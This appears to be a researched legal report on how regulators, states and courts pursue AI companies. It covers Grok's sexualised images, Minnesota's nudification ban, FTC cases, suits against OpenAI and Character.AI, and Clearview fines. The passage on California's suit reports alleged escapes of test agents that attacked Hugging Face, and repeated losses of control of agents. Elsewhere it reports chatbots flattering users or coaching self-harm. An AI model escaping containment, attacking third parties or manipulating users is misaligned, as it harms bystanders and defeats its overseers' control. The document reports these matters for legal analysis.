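*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that governments and regulators in at least eight countries had acted by 26 January. The table shows the situation on that date, except for Ireland, whose data protection authority opened its inquiry in February.

| Regulator | Date | Law | Question asked or demand made | Outcome at that stage |
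|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok, and file the required risk assessment first? | Formal proceedings opened |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February 2026 | GDPR | Did X handle personal data lawfully when Grok made and published sexualised images on the platform? | Inquiry opened |
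| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | January 2026 | Federal private-sector privacy law | Did X and xAI have valid consent to use people's data? | Existing inquiry widened to take in Grok and xAI |
| Brazil's consumer and data protection agencies, with federal prosecutors | January 2026 | Consumer and data protection law | Stop Grok producing fake sexualised images within 30 days | Warning of administrative and legal action |
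| India's technology ministry | January 2026 | Rules on when platforms are immune for users' posts | Why had X failed to stop the images spreading? | X blocked over 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts; officials reportedly dissatisfied |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | January 2026 | Communications law | Make Grok safe | Access blocked, then restored after X added safeguards |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | January 2026 | Rules for providers of electronic systems | Improve moderation and register as a provider | Access blocked; reopening conditional |

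Malaysia and Indonesia got the quickest results. They blocked the service before negotiating, so they did not first have to prove that the company had breached a detailed duty. They could also put pressure on a company whatever its corporate structure. But a block cuts off innocent users too, and it does not compensate victims. Ofcom needs a court order to block a site and says the law sets a high bar for one.

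The European cases deal mainly with X as a platform. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk's xAI sued again* quotes the Irish notice, which is limited to Grok's functions within X and so does not mention pictures that people make in the separate app and never post on X. The Canadian inquiry, like the British one, also covers xAI. In November 2026 the Irish authority separately asked X to stop training models on information about other people that an AI agent called Grok Bot had collected. X suspended that use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

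Online safety regulators exchange ideas through a network that has no enforcement powers. Jahangir describes authorities that agreed on principles but were divided by their legal systems and timetables. This division helps the public in some ways, because a company that satisfies one regulator still has to answer the others. It also means that companies have to answer the same questions under half a dozen laws.

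### Thirty-six counts in three American lawsuits

In the United States, victims filed the first suits within weeks. The political commentator Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told Fortune (2026) that X users were using Grok to sexualise photographs from her profile, including some that made her appear to be a minor. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* dates her suit in a New York state court to 15 January, and St. Clair amended it on 3 February. On 23 January, a woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action on behalf of adults in the federal court in San José, California. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another in the same court on 16 March, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material.

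The table shows how many counts each complaint contained under each kind of law.

| Kind of claim | St. Clair (12) | Adults' class action (11) | Teenagers (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other product defects, such as failure to warn | 2 | 1 | – |
| Negligence in some form | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right-of-publicity statute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive practices or unfair competition statute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
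| Public nuisance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | 1 | – | 1 |
| Defamation | 1 | 1 | – |
| Other privacy rights | – | 3 | – |
| New York's law on sexually explicit depictions | 1 | – | – |
| Unjust enrichment | 1 | – | – |
| Federal law on child sexual abuse material | – | – | 3 |
| Federal sex trafficking law | – | – | 1 |

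Six kinds of claim appear in all three suits: defective design, negligence, publicity rights, a consumer or unfair competition statute, public nuisance and intentional infliction of emotional distress. None of the 36 counts relies on copyright or the Lanham Act. Someone who took her own photograph may well own the copyright in it, but she would have to register it before suing, and users give X a broad licence over what they post. Copyright law would also treat the wrong as unauthorised copying, which is a small part of what the plaintiffs object to.

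The recurring claims are mostly general, and each fits the facts imperfectly. Publicity statutes concern commercial use, and xAI did not put the claimants in advertisements, so they would have to argue that making the images to order was itself a commercial use, perhaps because X sold subscriptions that included the feature. Public nuisance developed for harms to a community, such as blocked roads and pollution. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, and a judge may ask whether that conduct was xAI's or the user's.

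The design defect claim is the strongest in one respect, because a claimant normally has to point to a safer design and X adopted one in mid-January, when it stopped Grok's account from taking such requests. US evidence rules generally stop a jury from treating a later repair as proof that the earlier product was defective, but they allow it as proof that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that. However, product liability law developed around physical harm, and many courts limit recovery for distress alone. That is probably one reason the lawyers also pleaded torts that compensate distress directly.

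The teenagers have better laws available than the adults. Masha's Law, a federal statute, lets people who appear in child sexual abuse material sue for $150,000 each without proving the amount of their loss. The teenagers accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing such material. An adult has no equivalent federal claim against the maker of an image generator. The closest law for St. Clair is section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law, which covers sexually explicit fakes only if someone disclosed or published them.

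### No ruling yet on Section 230

No judge has decided whether Section 230 protects xAI in these cases. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described the teenagers' suit in March as a possible test of that question.

The trafficking count may be in the complaint partly because Congress added an exception to Section 230 in 2018 for certain civil trafficking claims. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the San José court, read that exception narrowly in a 2022 case against Reddit. It required the site's own conduct to amount to trafficking, so benefiting from what its users did was not enough. The teenagers would therefore have to show that xAI itself knowingly took part, which is hard to prove against a company that makes a general image tool.

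In 2026 the courts have been deciding where the cases should be heard. xAI wants them in Texas, citing X's terms of service. A New York judge ordered St. Clair's case moved there and in July refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In San José, xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts in late July to transfer the adults' class action too, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The location could affect how Section 230 applies, because appeals courts read it differently.

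By then the class action had four claimants. Three are X users who found altered pictures of themselves on the site in early January and reported them to X. The fourth, called South Carolina Roe in the court papers, learned from the authorities that her father had been arrested. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualise photographs of her as a child. KQED reports that he did not share the images on X. If he had done this in Britain, Ofcom could not have investigated the creation of the images in the standalone app. Her claim under American product liability law does not depend on whether anyone posted them.

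More suits followed in June, when a British Labour MP who had criticised Musk sued xAI over sexualised fakes of her, and in July, when two Arkansas families sued over images of daughters under fifteen. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. These details come from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The brief was written to persuade a judge that the harm is serious, but it cites court filings and news reports for these details.

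### The US Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act was signed in May 2025, before the Grok scandal. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic fake. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces this requirement.

The Act had three weaknesses against what happened on X:

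- Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal process, so the 48-hour duty was not yet in force in January.
- It covers nudity and sexual conduct, and a fake must be indistinguishable from a real picture, so it leaves out many of the swimwear images that made up part of the total.
- It deals with publication, so a person who makes an image in a private app and keeps it commits no offence under it.

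Victims also cannot sue under the Act. They can demand removal, but if a platform ignores them, they depend on the FTC to enforce the request. A removal duty helps someone who finds a picture within hours, but it would have done little for the women who testified to Minnesota legislators in February 2026. One of them learned that a family friend had used a photograph from her private Facebook account to make sexual images. He had done the same to more than 80 women, and she does not know where the images of her are.

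### New British rules on creation, chatbots and nudification tools

The British offence of creating or requesting an intimate image comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (SCL, *ICO announces investigation into Grok*, 2026). The government brought it into force during the scandal and made it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to Wiggin's *Grok controversy*. Regulated platforms must act proactively against priority offences, so the change adds to their duties as well as punishing individuals. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

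Asking a chatbot for such an image is now a crime, but that does not by itself make the company behind the chatbot responsible. Ministers therefore announced two further changes in the months around the scandal. One would make it an offence to supply tools designed to undress people in photographs. This ban fits dedicated "nudify" apps better than Grok, because undressing people is only one of many things a general chatbot can do. The other would put all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, which would close the gap Ofcom had described. That change would matter more for xAI, but new duties normally apply only to later conduct, so neither change would help Ofcom with the images of January 2026.

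### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota went furthest, by regulating the tool itself. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars companies from letting people access, download or use software that "nudifies" an image of an identifiable person. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, and MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright state ban on such technology. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) notes an exception for software that needs substantial technical or artistic skill from a human who controls the result, which presumably protects ordinary photo-editing programs.

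Under Minnesota's law, victims can sue for damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, the state will spend the penalties on services for victims of sexual assault, domestic violence and other crimes. The law applies even if nobody shares the image, so it covers the private creation that Ofcom could not investigate. Victims also do not need to identify the person who made the image. Evidence given to the legislature suggested that more than half do not know who it was.

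xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech by its content and covers too much. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports the company's calculation that users who made 100,000 such images could cost a business $50 billion. xAI says its own rules already prohibit sexualised images of people without their consent, and that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation.

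xAI's complaint that the law is too broad has some force. The law applies when software adds an "intimate part" that the original picture did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the individual. Minnesota's criminal code defines intimate parts to include the breast, buttocks and inner thigh, so a picture of someone in swimwear may qualify. xAI's example is an AI image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The law might cover that image even though nobody would think the match had happened, because the test is whether the body looks real and there is no obvious exception for satire. The state answers that most applications of the law are clearly constitutional, and that a company challenging a whole statute before anyone has enforced it must show that the unconstitutional applications outweigh the others. It also argues that the free speech interest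 belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit, on 4 September, without having to settle that argument. A company asking for an injunction has to show that it would suffer harm that money could not later put right. The governor had signed the law on 7 May, and Frank thought that xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared such harm. The state had contrasted xAI with the challengers to another Minnesota law due to take effect on the same day, on prediction markets, who sued in May and early June and had their arguments heard in time. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, also quotes Frank's finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

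xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported that Frank also declined to suspend the law while the appeal was pending. The appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, which earlier in 2026 reversed an injunction in another free speech case because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm instead of requiring evidence of it. That is a helpful precedent for Minnesota at this stage. It does not tell us whether the ban would survive a full First Amendment challenge, and California's law on election deepfakes fell at that point for covering too much.

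Minnesota's law against AI "nudification" may already be affecting Grok. According to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, people in different states could increasingly get different versions of the same chatbot. If xAI restricts Grok only in Minnesota, someone in Ohio can still use it to make a nude image from a photograph of a Minnesotan, and Minnesota would have to argue about how far its law extends beyond its borders.

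## Why do consumer protection laws take in so many claims?

Minnesota's legislators wrote a new statute to reach nudification tools, but most states that have sued AI companies have used consumer protection statutes that are decades old. These laws forbid misleading or unfair business conduct in general terms, without naming any technology, so they apply to a new product as soon as somebody sells it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in 2024, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets 'Fever Pitch' of AI Scams*.

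### What an enforcer has to show

The federal version is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs, so an enforcer needs to prove only one of them.

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions about the product. If a company targets a particular group, such as children, the agency judges reasonableness from that group's point of view. The agency can often presume materiality, and with it injury, so it may not need to find a customer who lost money.

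A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. Under the test summarised in Federal Reserve guidance for banks, an enforcer has to show that the practice does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, that they have no reasonable way to avoid that harm, and that it is greater than any benefit to consumers or competition. In December 2023 the FTC used this theory against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition cameras had led staff to accuse innocent shoppers of theft. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

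State statutes resemble section 5 but give enforcers more to work with.

| | Section 5 of the FTC Act | State statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The FTC; no private suits | The attorney general and, in nearly every state, consumers |
| Deception | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point | Usually much the same |
| Unfairness | Substantial, unavoidable injury that outweighs the benefits | Sometimes looser; Florida's test includes practices that are "immoral" or "unethical" and offend public policy |
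| Money | Generally no fine for a first breach; limited power to win refunds | Often a penalty for each violation, up to $10,000 in Florida if wilful |

Per-violation penalties can make a state suit far more expensive for a company than a federal one. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under thirteen use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of only ten thousand of these children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

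### The FTC's 2024 cases and the argument over Rytr

In September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases at once. Three concerned an old kind of fraud, the deceptive business opportunity, with AI added to the sales pitch, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The largest sum was in one of these, the case against Ascend Ecom, which allegedly took at least $25 million from customers, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*. The fourth case was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024) says the service did not perform as advertised. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, stop the misleading claims and tell certain subscribers about the case.

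All of these companies allegedly lied to their own customers. In the fifth case, against Rytr, the people at risk were shoppers who might read the reviews its tool generated. To hold the toolmaker responsible, the FTC argued that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, and that offering the review feature was itself unfair because the feature had little or no legitimate use. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews.

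One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman when the agency set the settlement aside in December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why it now thought both theories had failed. Earlier decisions had made a supplier liable in at least three situations:

- it gave sellers deceptive marketing material
- its product was inherently deceptive
- it knew, or had reason to know, that its customer would use the product to break the law

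In the agency's view, the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but nobody had alleged that Rytr knew the reviews were false, or even that anyone had published them. The unfairness theory failed for a similar reason, because the complaint did not show a likely injury. Ferguson argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

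The missing evidence of publication is a serious gap that would have troubled a court no matter who ran the agency. The pencil comparison is weaker, because the 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr's tool added specific details its users had not supplied, which a pencil cannot do. The order also did not rely on any change in the facts or the law since 2024. It relied on the public interest alone, which the statute allows as a ground for reopening a case. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* called the order the agency's first action to implement the AI Action Plan.

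The reversal did not end the FTC's AI cases. The order cites the DoNotPay settlement as the kind of enforcement that will continue. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Companies still risk federal action if they lie about their own AI products, but face much less risk if their customers might use those products to lie.

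General wording also gives enforcers a lot of discretion. In 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some companies as potentially deceptive if they alter a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urged the agency to withdraw the proposal.

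### From a family's lawsuit to the attorneys general

The clearest shift from private to state enforcement in this field began with Megan Garcia's wrongful death suit over her son. Several states started investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit and found potential breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, in what Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state.

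Kentucky's grievance was much the same as Garcia's, but its case was easier to prove. The state's main claims concern how the company designed and promoted the app, so it can seek penalties without proving that the app caused a death, as Garcia had to. LegalReader reports that the state wants at least $2,000 per violation and an order against future deceptive or unfair practices. Kentucky also relied on its new data protection statute. Character.AI answered that it had already stopped under-18s in the United States from having open-ended chats.

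Garcia's claim was still pending when the states began to investigate, so this was not substitution in the strict sense. She agreed to settle in the same month that Kentucky sued, but her settlement did not bind the state. When the company went bankrupt in October, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users' data in any sale.

### The states turn to OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint shows how much a general statute can cover. Florida lists nearly the same ten failings as both unfair and unconscionable practices, including weak age checks, features that encourage compulsive use and inadequate safety testing. Families plead many of these as design defects in product liability suits. Florida also alleges deception, citing OpenAI's assurances about safety and its claims that ChatGPT can handle complex tasks, and arguing that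 the chatbot's use of "I" and of emotional language falsely presents it as human.

Another count relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before certain online services collect data from children under thirteen. Florida argues that violating that law also violates the state statute, and it disclaims any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in state court. The count may be difficult to prove because the federal law applies to services directed at children or to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows children can enter a false date of birth, which is not quite the same as knowing that a given user is a child.

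Iowa, Arizona and six other states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, who on average spend under fifteen minutes a day on ChatGPT. Its spokesman said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

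California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns events before any product reached the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In August, fifteen other states demanded answers about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

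The table sets these suits beside two earlier settlements.

| State and date | Target | Main complaint | Result, or what the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, September 2024 | Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of patient records to hospitals | Probably inaccurate claims about how rarely its product invents things | Settled; accurate disclosure, no payment |
| Massachusetts, July 2025 | Earnest, a student lender | An AI lending model that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants | Settled for $2.5 million |
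| Kentucky, January 2026 | Character Technologies | Chatbots that endanger children | At least $2,000 per violation; order to stop |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | False safety claims; unsafe design | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation; order to stop |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Harm to children; deception of adults | Orders and penalties under state law |
| Texas, October 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Harmful advice; a product addictive to children | Relief under state consumer law |
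| California, November 2026 | OpenAI | Unsafe testing; misleading statements about safeguards | Penalties; order to remove the danger |

The sums in the table that companies have agreed to pay are small, and none comes from a company whose main product is a chatbot. The states' confidence probably comes more from social media cases. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which covered claims by nearly every state. The settlement gives states a good reason to sue chatbot companies, but it is weak evidence of how a court will rule, because it concerned different products and settlements create no precedent.

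### The cloned president

Consumer law applies only where there is a consumer, so it can miss serious AI deceptions. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer had thousands of voters called with a message in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice suggested that they save their votes for November. Kramer was not selling anything to the voters, so enforcers turned to election and telephone law.

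New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that the message did not name Biden, who was not on the ballot. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Jurors do not give reasons, so we do not know whether either argument persuaded them.

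The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a much simpler case. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chairwoman, and federal law forbids faking a caller's number to cause harm. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The case against Kramer would have been just as strong if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Kramer said he would not pay, and the FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to sue him for the money. The FCC was more likely to collect from Lingo because a phone company needs to stay on good terms with its regulator.

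Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer under the Voting Rights Act and a federal law on automated calls, among other laws. He did not defend the suit, and the court entered a default judgment ordering him to pay the voters $22,500.

The FCC proposed its fine on the same day in May 2024 that New Hampshire announced its criminal charges, and the voters had sued two months earlier. The enforcers were working in parallel, so the fine did not replace the criminal case after it failed. That was lucky for the public, because the fine did not depend on persuading a jury about the nature of a primary.

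### Credit-reporting law and hiring software

Job applicants who suspect that software rejected them unfairly usually turn to discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none. He sued Workday in 2023. Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if it performed their job of screening applicants. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty and over that they could join the age discrimination claim.

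Mobley still has to show that the software disadvantaged a protected group, which requires data that the company and its customers hold. An applicant who gets a poor score and doesn't know why may not be able to show this.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act avoids this problem. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate companies that compile files on people for lenders, insurers and employers. An employer that uses such a report must first tell the applicant and get permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting someone because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes. In January 2026 two women sued Eightfold AI in California, arguing that the match scores it gives employers are reports of this kind. They do not have to prove that the scores are biased or wrong. A wilful breach carries statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so the total can be large for software that scores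 millions of applicants.

Much depends on whether Eightfold is compiling reports on applicants or only supplying a tool with which employers assess information they already have. The company says it uses data that candidates provide or its customers hold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, supported the applicants' position in guidance from October 2024, then withdrew it in May 2025. As with Rytr, a federal agency's position changed with the administration. But here Congress lets individuals enforce the credit-reporting statute, so applicants can make the argument without the agency.

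Winning would give applicants notice, a copy of their score and a chance to correct it. It would not stop an employer from using an accurate score that happens to favour younger people, so the discrimination claim is still necessary. The two cases also have different claimants and targets, so they are weak evidence that anyone moved from one law to the other.

### Who falls outside, and what a warning does

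A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with an AI tool has not bought anything or been deceived, so in many states she would struggle to bring a consumer claim of her own. Lehrman and Sage overcame a similar difficulty in New York only because Lovo had also misled its subscribers. A public enforcer often has more options. California's statute forbids any "unlawful" business practice, so an enforcer can base a claim on a breach of another law. San Francisco's city attorney used the statute in 2024 against websites that undress people in photographs, and one operator later settled for $100,000.

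Hugging Face is in a similar position, since the alleged attack harmed it as a bystander and not as OpenAI's customer. California deals with this by alleging that OpenAI misled both customers and the public about its safeguards, and by adding a public nuisance claim, which does not require deception.

An honest warning can also defeat a deception claim. ChatGPT tells users that it can make mistakes, and the Georgia judge who ruled against Mark Walters in his defamation suit relied partly on such warnings. Florida argues that OpenAI's advertisements leave the warning out. That argument may succeed, because small print generally does not cure a misleading headline. But a company can meet the objection by changing its advertisements without changing the chatbot, much as Pieces could keep selling its software if it described the error rate accurately.

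Warnings are a weaker defense against an unfairness claim, particularly one involving children, because a child may not be able to avoid a harm just by reading about it. But Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury or death. The state can still seek penalties and an order to stop the conduct, but a parent in Garcia's position could not use the statute to recover damages for a child's death and would have to rely on product liability or negligence.

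## How far can data protection law stand in for other laws? The Clearview case

Consumer protection law mainly helps buyers and people misled by sellers. Data protection law covers anyone whose information an organisation uses, including people who have never dealt with it. European regulators could therefore act against Clearview, which had copied billions of photographs of strangers, and the ICO could open an inquiry into images that users make privately with Grok. American enforcers had to use state laws against Clearview, most of them written for other purposes, so the company's record allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches.

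### What data protection law requires

The GDPR and its UK counterpart apply to "personal data", which means any information relating to a living person who can be identified. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets this definition broadly, and held in 2017 that a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data. Photographs and voice recordings of identifiable people also qualify, as does a chatbot's output about a named person, even if the photographs are public or the output is false.

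A regulator examining an AI system usually has to answer four questions.

1. Does the law apply to the company? It does if the company has an establishment in the territory, offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour there.
2. Does the company have a lawful basis for using the data? There are six, including consent. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that they need the data for a genuine purpose and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.
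3. Is the company using specially protected data, such as health information or face measurements that identify someone? If so, it needs a further justification, such as explicit consent.
4. Has it met its general duties? These include using data fairly and openly, keeping them accurate, and responding when people ask to see, correct or delete them.

A company that fails to comply can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can also order it to delete data or stop using them, which may matter more. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then brought it back with clearer notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

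Data protection law, however, protects people, not works or businesses. Getty could not use it to defend a photograph of a mountain, and a novelist could not use it to claim a licence fee for a book.

### Illinois and the price of a weaker claim

Clearview measures the faces in the photographs it copies and stores the measurements as numbers. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, when its customers still included private companies.

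The United States has no general federal data protection law, but Illinois has had a Biometric Information Privacy Act since 2008. The Act requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting their face geometry. People can sue for statutory damages of $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sued Clearview under the Act and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Act, and it set up an opt-out for Illinois residents. The settlement included no damages for residents.

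Other people had sued Clearview for money, and a federal court in Chicago took over eleven of their proposed class actions. In *In re Clearview AI* (2026), the Seventh Circuit described how unequal their claims were. Illinois residents could sue under their state's biometric statute. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians relied on laws about publicity rights, privacy, unfair competition and computer crime, which the judges agreed were "more square-peg-round-hole in nature". Everyone else in the country had only a claim for unjust enrichment and a request for a declaration.

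The settlement reflected these differences in how it divided the fund. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares, each resident of the other three states five, and anyone else one. Lawyers rarely state how much less a substitute claim is worth, but these ratios are poor evidence of the claims' true value because all the claimants who approved the split came from the favoured states. The court overturned the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody had negotiated solely for the people getting one share.

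The settlement fund was unusual because Clearview had little cash. A retired judge who mediated the talks said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The class's lawyers instead accepted the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million on a January 2024 valuation. The class would collect if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Otherwise, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

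Two class members objected that this tied victims' compensation to the growth of the business they had sued to stop. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, also complained that class members might get nothing in return for giving up their claims. The appeals judges thought neither point was enough to reject the settlement, since the likely alternative was bankruptcy. They noted that the ACLU settlement had already weakened the class's best claims for an order against Clearview. The case is now back with the trial court, and the class has received nothing.

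A separate suit in California relies on the state constitution and on privacy and consumer law. Biometric Update reported that a jury trial is due to start on 1 March 2027, which would be the first jury trial involving Clearview.

### Vermont's consumer protection suit

Vermont sued Clearview in March 2020 under the state's Consumer Protection Act and a new law on data brokers (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2020). Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its searches and that Section 230 gave it near-absolute immunity. The court rejected both arguments that September, an early win for the state (Mountain Times, *Attorney general aims to stop facial recognition company from collecting, selling images*, 2020).

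Vermont had to show that Clearview's collection of faces was "unfair", and in December 2023 Judge Helen Toor refused to rule for the state without a trial. Technology and social norms were changing too quickly for her to decide the question on written filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case* (2023). An Illinois judge would not have had to decide whether collecting faces was unfair, because that state's biometric statute already requires consent.

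The case then failed for reasons unrelated to privacy. A judge dismissed it because the state had sued in the wrong county. Vermont refiled in April 2025, and on 12 December Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court dismissed the new suit, *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc*, because his court had no power over the company. He explained that a state court can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has deliberately dealt with the state. Clearview had no customers in Vermont and had not singled out Vermonters. Its database included their faces, but that connected the company to the people and not to the state. Richardson contrasted Clearview with Meta, which has contracts with tens of thousands of Vermont teenagers and sells advertising aimed at them.

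A company that never deals with the people whose data it takes is therefore harder to sue in their home state than one that signs them up. Charity Clark, the attorney general, told VTDigger, "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased." She called on the legislature to act. A new statute could define the wrong more clearly, but it could not by itself remove the limit on jurisdiction, which comes from the US Constitution.

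### European fines and the attempts to collect them

On 27 May 2021 Privacy International, a British charity, and three other groups complained about Clearview to regulators in five countries. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that all five found against the company. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order. Austria imposed no fine, but ordered the company to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Dutch authority, which acted separately, fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

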